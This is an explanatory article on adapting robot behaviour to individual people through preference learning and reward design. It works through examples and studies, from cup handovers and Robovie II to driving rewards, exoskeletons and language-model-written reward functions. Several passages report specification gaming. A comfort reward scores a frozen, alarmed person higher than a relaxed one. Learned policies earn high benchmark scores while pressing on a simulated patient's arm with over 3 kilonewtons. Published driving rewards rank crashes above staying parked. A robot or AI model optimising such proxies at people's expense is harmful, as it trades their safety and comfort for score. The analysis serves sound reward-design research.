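# Adapting robot behaviour to individual human preferences: preference learning, reward design and the risk of a wrong objective

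## Robot behaviour, preferences and reward functions

Adapting a robot to individual preferences means changing how it carries out a task to suit a particular person. For example, a robot arm may hand a cup to different people. One recipient is in a hurry and does not mind the arm coming close. Another is cautious and will happily wait a little longer if the arm keeps its distance. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz et al., 2026), a paper on robots that adjust how hard they press on a table or a piece of cloth, calls what the robot should do the task and how it should do it the style. In the cup example, both recipients want the same task done in different styles.

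Some aspects of a robot handover have reasonable starting values, but people differ in ways that a single value cannot cover. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) reports that Cakmak and colleagues found in 2011 that people perceived a smooth handover at 0.225 metres per second as safe and efficient. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2023), Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues watched 68 people with no experience of the robot take objects from its gripper. The gripper opened when it sensed a pull of 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object, or after ten seconds if it sensed no such pull. Some participants pulled the object free within three seconds of touching it, some pulled hesitantly at first, and others held on without pulling. Some of those who held on told the robot aloud to let go, which had no effect. Over repeated handovers, 48 of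 the 68 changed how they took the object, 27 of them between pulling and not pulling. Khanna and colleagues conclude that the grip release should suit the current user and change during the interaction. However, their data do not establish what each person wanted, because someone who waits without pulling may like a slow release or may not know how the gripper works.

### Trajectories, features, parameters and policies

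To adapt a style, an engineer first has to describe it in numbers. At any moment the robot is in a state, which covers whatever its sensors report (joint angles, camera images, forces at the wrist), and it takes an action, such as a command to its motors. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one execution of a behaviour. Trajectories are long. In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm handed objects to people who were walking past. Its controller ran 200 times a second and an average handover took 3.2 seconds, or about 640 steps.

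People notice a few overall properties of a robot's movement rather than its 640 separate motor commands. A feature is a measurable form of such a property. The cup example needs two features, speed and clearance. Speed ranges from 0 for the slowest movement the designer allows to 1 for the fastest. Clearance is the smallest distance between the arm and the person during the handover, scaled from 0 for contact to 1 for the farthest point at which the person can still reach the cup.

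A behaviour parameter is a number that sets how the robot performs the task. Kim and colleagues worked with four: the stiffness and damping of the arm, which together determine how firmly it follows its planned path when someone pushes or pulls on it; a forecasting time, which sets how far ahead of the person's current position the controller aims; and the force at which the gripper lets go. If that force is too low, the robot drops the object early, and if it is too high, the person has to tug. Parameters are easy to confuse with features because a word like "speed" can name either a setting chosen before the movement or a measurement of the resulting trajectory. Even with the speed parameter at its maximum, the arm may slow down because the person stepped into its path, and the speed feature of that trajectory will then be low.

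The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. In Robledo and colleagues' system, the policy also takes the style as an input, so the same state can lead to different actions for different people. With the cup half a metre from the recipient, the policy would keep the arm moving for the hurried user and stop it for the cautious one.

### The reward as a weighted sum

A reward function is a rule that gives each trajectory a score, which the robot tries to make as high as possible. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses the form that is most common in this literature, a linear combination of features:

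R = w · Φ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + …

Φ lists a trajectory's features, here speed and clearance, and w lists the reward weights, one for each feature, which represent a person's preferences. Suppose a hurried user has weights (2, 0), so only speed counts, and a cautious user has weights (0, 2), so only clearance counts. The robot can produce trajectory A, which is fast and close, with features (0.9, 0.2), or trajectory B, which is slow and distant, with features (0.3, 0.8). For the hurried user, A scores 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.8 and B scores 0.6. For the cautious user, A scores 0.4 and B scores 1.6.

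| | Trajectory A (0.9, 0.2) | Trajectory B (0.3, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried user, w = (2, 0) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Cautious user, w = (0, 2) | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The features are the same for both users because they describe the movement, not the person. Only the weights differ, which reverses the order of the two trajectories. A third user with weights (1, 1) would score both trajectories at 1.1 and have no reason to prefer either. Multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number changes the scores but not their order, so (2, 0) and (4, 0) always lead to the same choice of trajectory.

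In many robot systems, a trajectory's score is the sum of the rewards for each step. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for learning rewards from people's choices, gives each state and action a reward and adds these up along the trajectory. It also lets the designer define features of the trajectory as a whole. Clearance has to be defined this way because it is a smallest distance, not a sum over steps. An arm that stays far away for three seconds but brushes the person's sleeve for a tenth of a second has a clearance of 0, whatever its average distance.

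Bıyık and colleagues assume a linear reward because it keeps the calculations tractable, but a linear reward cannot represent a preference for medium speed if speed itself is the feature. A positive weight favours the fastest movement and a negative weight the slowest. The designer can instead use a feature such as closeness to half speed, which equals 1 at a speed of 0.5 and falls to 0 at either end of the scale. Trajectory A then scores 0.2 on the new feature and trajectory B scores 0.6. However, somebody has to think of that feature first. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, note that designers typically code the features by hand, and that a poor set gives a model that fails to capture what the user prefers or to perform the task properly. They had a neural network learn additional features from the user's choices. Bıyık (2020),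 in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a flexible statistical model.

The cup example also shows a second weakness. Under the weights (2, 0), a trajectory with features (1, 0) scores 2.0 and beats trajectory A. In that trajectory the arm hits the person at full speed, which even someone in a hurry does not want. The zero weight on clearance is harmless as long as the robot chooses only between A and B, but it becomes dangerous once the robot can search through every movement its arm can make.

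### Reinforcement learning and the two routes to adaptation

A reward function ranks trajectories but does not produce them. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning a policy by trial and error. At each step the robot observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total reward over a trajectory rises on average. It has to try unfamiliar actions as well as those that have scored well, because a policy that only repeats its early successes may never find a better movement. Early attempts are clumsy and learning can take a very large number of them, which is a good reason to run them in simulation before a person stands in front of the arm. If engineers already have an accurate model of how the arm moves, a planner can use it to compute a high-scoring trajectory.

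Engineers can fit the robot to a person in two ways. One is to search the behaviour parameters directly, by trying a setting, judging how well it went and trying another. The judgement can come from a formula that a designer wrote or from the person. Kim and colleagues used people's judgements. Their search algorithm estimated how much people would like each combination of stiffness, damping, forecasting time and release force, and updated the estimate from comparisons between handovers. After 20 rounds it settled on one combination, with a release threshold of 7.1 in a permitted range of 5 to 20. Eight participants then compared this setting with random ones from the same ranges, five times each, and chose the tuned setting in 29 of 40 cases.

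That is decent evidence that the search found something better than chance, but it is weaker than it looks, because random settings are easy to beat and the significance test treated 40 choices from only eight people as independent. It is also of little use for understanding individual preferences, because the search produced one setting for everybody. Kim and colleagues cite differences in height and walking speed as reasons to want a more personal system.

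The other route is to learn the reward weights and then plan. In *APReL*, the robot starts with a range of possible weights, narrows it as the person picks favourites among trajectories, and can use the result to optimise its behaviour. The learned weights describe the person's priorities, and the robot can apply them to movements the person has never seen. Suppose someone moves a chair and the robot finds a new trajectory C with features (0.6, 0.5). The robot can immediately use the weights to score C at 1.2 for the hurried user and 1.0 for the cautious one, which places it between A and B for both. A parameter search yields only the winning setting, without explaining why it won, and may have to start again when the furniture moves.

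The number of combinations in a parameter search also grows quickly. Four parameters with ten values each allow 10,000 combinations, while the cup example has two weights. However, a parameter search can succeed without anybody knowing which features matter. If a person dislikes the noise of the motors, a search may find a quiet setting by chance, whereas a reward based only on speed and clearance cannot represent the complaint. Neither method is quick for the user. Robledo and colleagues object that learning a reward from demonstrations or comparisons takes either considerable effort or many rounds of questions, and they adapt the policy through its style input instead.

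### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

All of this is loosely called personalisation, but it matters who makes the change and what the robot keeps afterwards. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), which is mostly about the ethical risks of robots that model their users, distinguishes three terms.

Customisation is a change that the user specifies, such as choosing the robot's voice or, for the cup robot, moving a slider marked "distance" in an app. The user can see what has changed and why, but has to make the change, which disadvantages people without the time or confidence to adjust settings. Adaptation is the robot's own response to its surroundings, such as lowering its voice in a noisy room or slowing its arm when anyone walks into its path. The robot needs no record of who that person is, and may rely on assumptions about an average user.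 In personalisation, the robot builds, keeps and updates a model of one individual, as when an assistive robot times its reminders to an older person's daily routine. A cup robot would be personalising if it stored (0, 2) under the cautious user's name and used it the next morning.

By these definitions, the walking handovers of Kim and colleagues are adaptation, because the arm followed each receiver's path but used the same settings for everyone. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), a person controlling the robot remotely went further and, without being told to, adjusted the timing of handovers to individual users. The autonomous policy that learned from this operator performed much worse than the operator. Andriella and colleagues treat their terms as regions on a continuum, and real systems often combine them.

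One such mixture is Flourish 1, a household robot with two arms on a wheeled base from the French start-up Flourish. According to the maker's account in *Flourish 1*, an article in the retailer Digitec's magazine, the owner lists the steps of a chore in an app, then uses a smartphone to guide the robot through it several times, for about 30 minutes in all. About an hour later the robot should be able to do the chore alone. Antoine Marcel, the company's founder, explains in the interview *Un robot domestique qui apprend vos tâches en 30 minutes* that Flourish then fine-tunes a model (trains an existing one further) for that task and that home. So the owner starts the change, as in customisation, and the robot learns a model of how this owner does things, as in personalisation.

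Erculisse (2026), in *Ce robot français à 3100 € range vos vêtements, arrose vos plantes*, gives a success rate of 80%. Digital Trends' *Flourish 1 promises to learn household chores in 30 minutes* treats the list of chores as company claims and advises buyers to wait for independent tests. The company plans to deliver the first 50 units in December 2026. Even if the claims hold up, they mostly concern whether the robot completes the task, such as getting a shoe to the closet, rather than how fast its arm should swing past a person on the way. Half an hour of steering by phone may also reveal more about the phone controls than about the owner's preferences.

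### True and proxy reward

The worked example took each user's weights as known, but in practice they are not. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) assumes that only the human user knows the reward. Even the user may not know it exactly, since Bıyık points out that people find it difficult to put reward values on a movement they have just seen. The true reward is the score that the person's own preferences would give. The proxy reward is the score the robot optimises, whether a designer wrote it or an algorithm learned it from data.

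The difference between the proxy reward and the true reward matters because optimising the proxy raises the true reward only as far as the two agree. If a robot uses the hurried user's weights to serve the cautious user, it will choose trajectory A and record a score of 1.8. The cautious user's true reward will be only 0.4, whereas trajectory B would have given 1.6.

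## Rewards written by hand from signs of comfort

When the robot serves the cautious user with trajectory A, the user's reaction may reveal a mistake that the score of 1.8 does not. Someone who finds the arm too close may step back or look away. An unintended reaction like this is a comfort signal when it is read as evidence of comfort or discomfort. Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction*, built a robot that adjusted itself to people using two such signals and a one-line reward function.

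The robot was Robovie II, a humanoid on wheels, and the team let it tune six behaviour parameters. Three were distances (intimate, personal and social, for different kinds of interaction). The others were how much the robot met the person's gaze, how long it waited, and how fast it gestured. The person did not have to rate anything. The robot computed its reward from what the person did:

R = −0.2 × (millimetres the person moved) + 500 × (share of the time the person looked at the robot)

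The first term penalises movement, on the assumption that a person at a comfortable distance has no reason to shift, while someone who feels crowded backs away and someone who feels too far off steps in. The second term treats looking at the robot as a sign of ease. With these weights, one extra percentage point of looking adds 5 points to the reward, the same amount that 25 millimetres of movement subtracts.

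This reward is a weighted sum like the one for the cup, where the weights expressed what each user wanted. Here the weights are −0.2 and 500 for everybody, so they express the designers' belief about what comfort looks like. People differ only in the features, which measure how their bodies respond. A restless person loses points at every setting, but this does no harm because the search compares only that person's own scores. The reward can mislead the search for people who move less or look more when they are uncomfortable.

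### Estimating the slope from ten variants

Mitsunaga and colleagues searched the parameters with policy-gradient reinforcement learning. This method estimates the gradient, or slope, of the reward, which shows whether the reward rises or falls as each parameter increases. It then adjusts the parameters to increase the reward. The robot has to estimate the slope by trying different parameter values because nobody has a formula for how a given person will react to a faster gesture.

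It starts from the current values of its six parameters and makes ten variants. In each variant, it randomly raises or lowers each parameter a little, or leaves it unchanged. The robot interacts with the person using each variant and records the reward. Then, for each parameter, the robot averages the rewards separately for the variants that raised it, lowered it and left it unchanged. The table shows this calculation for two of the six parameters, with invented numbers.

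| | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal distance (now 1.0 m) | 420 (4 variants) | 400 (3 variants) | 330 (3 variants) | 420 − 330 = +90 |
| Gesture speed | 365 (3 variants) | 385 (3 variants) | 405 (4 variants) | 365 − 405 = −40 |

A parameter stays where it is if the unchanged setting had the best average. Otherwise it moves in the direction of the slope. To keep the step the same size, the method divides the slopes by their combined length, √(90² + 40²) ≈ 98, which gives about +0.91 for distance and −0.41 for speed. With step sizes of 0.1 metres and 10%, the robot now stands at 1.09 metres and gestures about 4% more slowly. The method then makes ten new variants around these settings.

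Ten variants are very few for six parameters with three options each, which allow 729 combinations. The method can work with so few because every variant carries information about all six parameters at once, but its estimates are noisy. Suppose the person takes a 600-millimetre step to ease a stiff leg during one of the three fast variants. The step lowers that variant's score by 120 points and the average for fast gestures by 40, which doubles the estimated slope for speed. The robot would mistake the stiff leg for a strong dislike of fast gestures.

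### What happened to the fifteen subjects

Fifteen people took part, but Mitsunaga and colleagues excluded three who neither moved nor looked away, however badly the robot behaved. The formula gives 500 points at every setting for a person who stands still and looks at the robot throughout, so the method has no slope to follow. Excluding the three is reasonable for testing whether the search works when there is a signal. But a robot that has to deal with whoever walks up to it would also have to serve people like them, who were a fifth of the participants. The abstracts of the 2008 paper and its conference version, *Robot Behavior Adaptation for Human-Robot Interaction based on Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2005), both give the number of subjects as twelve.

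For the remaining twelve, the team compared the robot's final settings with the preferences that people stated. (Whether a stated preference is the right yardstick is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

| Parameter | Subjects for whom the final value was within or near the stated preference (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Intimate distance | 8 |
| Personal distance | 7 |
| Social distance | 10 |
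| Gaze | 7 |
| Waiting time | 6 |
| Gesture speed | 5 |

The paper gives two different counts for social distance, so the 10 is less certain than the other figures. If the 10 is right, the column adds up to 43 of 72, or 60%.

These results may overstate the robot's success, because a setting can end near a person's preference if it started there. The distance between the settings and the stated preferences did not change by a statistically significant amount from beginning to end, so the group data give no firm evidence that the robot adapted successfully. They do not show that it failed to adapt either, because a test of this kind with twelve people would miss a modest improvement.

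Mitsunaga and colleagues nonetheless claim at least partial adaptation for 11 of the 12 people. They base this claim on looking at each person separately, an approach that has some merit. A person who does not care how long the robot waits will give no signal about waiting, so that parameter will drift. Averaging it with the others can hide a real improvement in the distances the person did care about.

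However, "at least partial" is a very easy standard with six parameters. If it means that at least one parameter ended near the stated preference, then a robot whose settings each had an independent 30% chance of doing so would pass for 1 − 0.7⁶ = 88% of people, or between 10 and 11 of the 12. A result of 11 therefore hardly distinguishes a robot that adapts from one whose settings are occasionally right by chance. Counting the three excluded people as failures would lower the result to 11 of 15. The published abstract says that the results suggest adaptation, which is already somewhat generous, and the abstract on an author's web page says that the study shows it.

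### When discomfort earns more reward

More data could fix the problems of noise and small samples, but it would make another problem with the reward worse. Two invented cases illustrate this. In the first, the robot gestures at a speed the person likes. The person is relaxed, shifts about by 500 millimetres and looks at the robot 80% of the time. In the second, the robot gestures much too fast, and the same person freezes and stares at the arm, moving 100 millimetres and looking at the robot 100% of the time.

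- Relaxed: −0.2 × 500 + 500 × 0.8 = −100 + 400 = 300
- Frozen: −0.2 × 100 + 500 × 1.0 = −20 + 500 = 480

The robot earns 180 more points from the person who freezes. A search for the highest reward will therefore raise the gesture speed, and a more effective search will do so sooner.

No choice of positive weights makes the relaxed case score higher than the frozen one. Suppose the reward subtracts *a* points per millimetre of movement and adds *b* points for full attention. The frozen case then scores 400*a* + 0.2*b* more than the relaxed one, which is positive for any positive *a* and *b*. Penalising gaze instead would correct the ranking for this person if the penalty were large enough, but it would work badly for everyone who looks away when uneasy. The two features do not contain the information needed to tell attention from alarm.

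The case is plausible. Subject 3 in the study stared at the robot when its gestures were fast, and gesture speed has the lowest count in the table. Both observations fit the explanation, but one subject and a difference of one or two people between rows are not enough to establish it.

### Reward design and the designer's test cases

Reward design means choosing the features and weights that define what the robot will optimise. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain that this is hard because a task like driving has many attributes that matter, from progress to passenger comfort, and designers have to measure each one and combine them all into a single number. They found no established method for judging whether one reward function serves people better than another, so designers write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does and change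 the weights until it behaves acceptably. The teams behind eight publications on driving told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used this kind of trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

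The cup robot shows why this tends to produce weights that suit only the situations the designer tried. Suppose a designer wants a robot for the cautious user and tests whether it prefers the slow, distant trajectory B (0.3, 0.8) to the fast, close trajectory A (0.9, 0.2). It does so whenever the weight on clearance is larger than the weight on speed, so the weights (1, 1.1) and (1, 5) both pass, and the designer has no reason to prefer one to the other. Now the robot moves to a narrower kitchen, where the choice is between a fast movement (0.9, 0.3) and a slow one (0.3, 0.7). Under (1, 5) the slow movement scores higher, by 3.8 to 2.4. Under (1, 1.1) the fast one scores higher, by 1.23 to 1.07, and the arm passes close to a person who hates that. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same observation, that designers have particular training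 scenarios in mind and robots then meet others.

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train a simulated agent on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was for the agent to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The participants had to set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

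For 83% of the participants, the best policy under the reward they had written solved the task when food and water were in adjacent corners. That fell to 47% when food and water were in opposite corners. Distance matters because the agent may become thirsty on the way from water to food. On the smaller of the study's two grids, that walk takes three steps at best and nine at worst, and the chance of finishing it without becoming thirsty is 0.9³ = 73% for the short walk and 0.9⁹ = 39% for the long one. If the designer has given the agent some reward for merely not being thirsty, the long walk can stop being worth the risk, so the same four reward values that work in one layout can make the agent stay at the water and starve in the other.

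Booth and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to how people think about reward values. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states by how good they were and assigned rewards accordingly. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative values for the other two. These values rank the states sensibly, but the learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so the best policy is to drink for ever and collect 0.3 again and again. Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards adding up.

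The study also found that people fitted their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted another that scored 1,031. The criterion is a little lenient, since a participant counts as overfitting if any earlier attempt beats the final one on any of the three. The evidence is also limited because seven participants were undergraduates and everybody worked on a single toy problem. Still, the team's computer experiments support the finding. The team ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, changed one setting of the algorithm, ranked them again, and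 found almost no relation between the two rankings.

Comfort weights can be wrong in the same way. The values −0.2 and 500 might suit people standing in a quiet room. Someone in a wheelchair or behind a desk cannot easily back away, so the movement term would barely change and the robot would be optimising almost entirely for gaze.

### Checking a reward before a robot optimises it

If watching the trained robot is a poor test, one can test the reward itself. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. The simplest is to take two trajectories that everybody would rank the same way and see whether the reward gives the better one a higher score. For driving, they compared a car that stays parked with a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine published rewards for which they could calculate the scores, seven gave the crash the higher score.

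It is easy to write a reward that ranks outcomes in the wrong order by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each per cent of the route and loses 20 for a collision. A crash at the halfway point scores 50 − 20 = 30, while a parked car scores 0. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the crash's score to −50, below that of staying parked. A second check is to find the probability of arriving safely, *p*, above which driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked. The two are equal when 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 0, which gives *p* = 1/3. So the corrected reward still favours driving even if the car crashes on almost two trips in three. None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of how often such drivers crash (although one of the nine was for a racing game, where that standard is unfair).

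The designers of Robovie II could have done the first check by writing down a pleasant interaction and an unpleasant one and comparing their scores, as in the example of the person who freezes. This takes ten minutes and doesn't require a robot. It works only if the designer thinks of the right pair, which is harder for someone who has never seen a person freeze. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the idea into a metric that measures how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences over sets of trajectories. The metric can mislead if those preferences do not reflect what the person really thinks.

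Language models now write many reward functions. In a method called Eureka, a model proposes several as code, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best reward function using training statistics. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods of this type and finds that they can produce policies that score highly by behaving in ways nobody wanted. One policy, which had learned to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm, scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, a thousand times the pull that opened the gripper in Khanna and colleagues' handovers. On a set of tasks for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward, and raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural.

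Only two people rated the movements, and both had written the paper, so the exact numbers mean little. But no larger panel would approve of a robot pressing on a patient's arm with 3 kilonewtons. A person or model watching the robot may also miss such errors. On the assistive tasks, the raters' impression of whether the robot had completed its task correlated only weakly with the benchmark score (0.36), probably because contact force isn't visible in a video. The two raters also agreed less on whether a movement looked natural (0.54) than on whether the task was done (0.83). Style is harder to judge than success, which makes that judgement harder to automate.

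### Faces, pupils and brain signals

Sensors have improved a great deal since 2008, and it is natural to hope that a better signal would solve the problem of the staring subject. *Control Without Control* (2026) lists signals that researchers on assistive robots have tried, including gaze, heart rate, skin conductance, wincing and brain activity.

Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *SensHRPS*, tested whether eye tracking can reveal if a person is comfortable with a robot's distance. Nineteen people wore tracking glasses and chatted for three minutes at each of four distances with Ameca, a humanoid 187 centimetres tall. Average comfort fell from 8.32 out of 10 at two metres to 7.64 at half a metre. Comfort varied much more between people, with a standard deviation of about 2 at most distances, which is a reason to fit the distance to the individual. However, everyone began at two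 metres and moved closer, so the small decline could also come from people tiring of talking to the robot.

Their best statistical model classified 67% of recordings correctly as comfortable or not comfortable. The precision and recall they report imply that 49 of the 76 recordings belonged to the more common class, so the model was barely better than a program that always gave that answer, which would be right 64% of the time. The most useful cue was the smallest diameter of the pupil, whereas in an earlier study of people talking to people it was a property of where they looked. A designer who took the weights from the earlier study would have given the robot the wrong cue. Pupils also respond to mental effort, and a person may be thinking hard about an answer while feeling at ease.

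Facial expressions can be misread in the same way. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), software often labelled participants' expressions as "Sad" or "Disgust" when the video showed that they were concentrating on a question. A robot that backed off in response to these labels would do so while the person was trying to understand it.

Brain signals look more promising because they are more specific. When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a response called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can pick up. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the response is involuntary and does not interrupt the task, but that many earlier systems needed calibrating for each user. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain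 Signals* (2025) added the signal to the reward of a robot arm that had to reach past obstacles. The arm learned faster, but its success rate depended on the weight given to the signal, and the consistent gains across subjects came with the best-performing weight. A designer still has to choose that weight, and choosing it by results is trial and error again. Error signals also suit collisions better than matters of style, because it is far from obvious that a slightly brisk gesture registers as an error.

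*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who steer two pairs of robot arms by hand. It estimates the operator's state from face video, heart signals and arm movements. If the estimated probability of stress, frustration, fatigue or sadness stays above a threshold for a full second, the robot takes over part of the task in a fixed way. Operators in a pilot reviewed their own recordings and labelled how they had felt, so the estimates do not rely on an outsider's reading of their faces. The more important difference from Robovie II is that the signal only triggers help. The robot does not search for whatever behaviour makes the operator look calmest, so a misread face leads to an unneeded intervention but does not push the robot's behaviour further and further in the wrong direction.

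In a study with 30 people, the system raised the share of time they spent in what Liang and colleagues call productive states (focused or happy) by up to 39.7%. The comparison was with steering entirely by hand, so some or all of the gain may come from getting help at all, regardless of what triggered it. Liang and colleagues call the system a prototype and do not claim to have validated it.

People may also notice that a robot is adapting without feeling more comfortable. In a very small pilot of *StretchBot* (2026), a robot that guides people through stretching exercises, participants rated the adaptive version far higher than a scripted one for adaptability (3.67 against 1.67) but slightly lower for comfort.

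## What counts as a person's preference

Mitsunaga and colleagues judged their robot by comparing its final settings with what people said they liked. However, two of their subjects reported a satisfaction with the robot that did not match the preferences they had stated. What people say is only one of five things that a robot might treat as the preference:

- what the person says they want
- what they choose when someone shows them options
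- how they do the task themselves
- how they feel while the robot does it
- what is good for them

All five often agree, in which case it doesn't matter which one the robot follows. But any two can differ, as these invented cases show.

| Pair | A case where they differ |
|---|---|
| Says, chooses | A man asks the arm to stay as far away as possible, then picks the closer of two handovers because he doesn't have to stretch. |
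| Says, does | A woman calls herself a patient driver and overtakes everything on the road. |
| Says, feels | A polite visitor tells the robot that its speed is fine and tenses up at every movement. |
| Says, benefits | An older man asks the robot to fetch everything and loses the short walks that kept him steady on his feet. |
| Chooses, does | A cook who chops very fast picks the slowest setting when the robot holds the knife. |
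| Chooses, feels | A commuter picks the fastest handover to save time and finds it unpleasant every morning. |
| Chooses, benefits | A warehouse worker picks the back support that feels most powerful, though a weaker one would protect him better. |
| Does, feels | A nurse hands out cups briskly and flinches when a robot hands her one at the same speed. |
| Does, benefits | A man lifts boxes with a bent back, and a robot that learns his technique will help him go on hurting himself. |
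| Feels, benefits | A stretch hurts a stiff shoulder and loosens it. |

### Cars that copy their passengers

Copying how a person does a task is attractive because the robot needn't ask any questions. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want a self-driving car to drive the way they do. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile track in a simulator. On a later day, they rode as passengers through four tasks from the same track, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car. They experienced each task in four styles: their own recorded driving, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. The team did not tell them that one style was their own, and changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that they would not recognise it. After each task, the passengers rated how much they would want each style every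 day and how similar it was to their own driving.

To compare the styles, Basu and colleagues averaged features such as the distance to the car in front into a defensiveness score. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and the preferred styles were on average more defensive than the participants' own (p = 0.012). Yet on each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, and between 46% and 67% were wrong about which one that was. One participant, after watching a replay of their own lane change, remarked that the car had left more room than they would have. The defensiveness of the style people took for their own correlated strongly with that of the style they preferred (0.86), but less with that of their actual style (0.40).

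The study is small, and its main test treats about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, and six people never preferred another style to their own. The correlation of 0.86 is ambiguous because the same interview asked about both preference and similarity. People may have wanted a car that drives like them, or they may have enjoyed a ride and concluded that the driving style must be their own.

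In a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), only some participants preferred a style like their own, while most favoured a passive one. Together, the two studies are decent evidence that a car shouldn't assume its passenger wants it to drive as they do. They are much weaker evidence about how much its style should differ from the passenger's, since Basu and colleagues offered only four styles and the ideal one may not have been among them.

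### Settings that people choose for themselves

Another approach is to let people adjust the robot themselves. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, did this with motorised ankle braces that help push the foot off the ground at each step. Twelve people who knew about the technology and 12 who did not walked on a treadmill and tuned two behaviour parameters by touching points on a blank grid on a tablet: the peak strength of the push, and when in the stride that peak came. Nobody told them what the two axes meant, and the team shuffled the layout between trials, so they had to choose settings by how the braces felt.

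Participants took 105 seconds on average to settle on a preference. The preferred strength ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres and the preferred timing from 54.1% to 59.2% of the stride. When the same people repeated the search, their answers had an average standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres and 1.5% of the stride.

These figures make a good case that people differ in the strength they want. If all 24 had the same ideal and merely tuned imprecisely, single settings would spread over about 3.9 standard deviations, or 6.6 newton-metres, and the actual spread was 11.5. The case is weaker for timing, where imprecision alone could spread single settings over 5.9% of the stride and the actual spread was 5.1%. (Averages over several trials would spread less, so some of the difference in timing may still be real.)

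An expert could not easily have guessed the settings users preferred. The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022) reports that height and weight, which experts often use to tune exoskeletons, had no effect on these preferences. According to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020* (2022), nobody turned the strength up to its maximum, so a reward with a positive weight on strength would have been wrong for every participant.

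### Preferred settings and energy saved

Engineers usually tune an exoskeleton to reduce the energy the wearer uses to walk, which they measure from the wearer's breathing. Ingraham and colleagues did not determine how the settings people prefer relate to energy use. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this relationship for a hip exoskeleton in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*. Eleven people tuned four timings for about 11 minutes, and with the settings they chose they used 16.6% less energy than when they wore the device without assistance.

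The team then shifted each timing by 4% and 8% of the stride in both directions and found no significant change in the saving. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from getting help at roughly the right time. The participants' fine-tuning must have served something other than efficiency, such as comfort, or no particular purpose.

Young, Foss and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, found no relation between preference and energy use. Ten people wore a hip exoskeleton that helped either to swing the leg forward or to push it back, at different moments in the stride. After each ten-minute walk, they nodded or shook their heads to show whether they preferred it to the one before. Nine of the ten preferred help with the forward swing, although help with the backward push tended to save more energy (8.4% against 6.1% at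 the best average timings). The participants did tend to prefer powered walking, which usually took less energy than unpowered walking.

A likely explanation is that most savings are too small to feel. *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* reports that the smallest change in energy use people reliably notice is about 23% on average. Exoskeletons have typically saved about 10%, which an average user would detect 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Wearers can't take a saving into account if they can't feel it, so the setting they choose is poor evidence about energy use, even if they care a great deal about saving energy.

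### Tolerance ranges

So far a preference has meant one best value for each parameter. A tolerance range is the set of values a person finds about as good as the best one. If R(d) is how much someone likes a handover at distance d, the tolerance range contains every distance at which R(d) is within ε of its maximum. Here ε is a loss small enough that the person would not bother to correct it.

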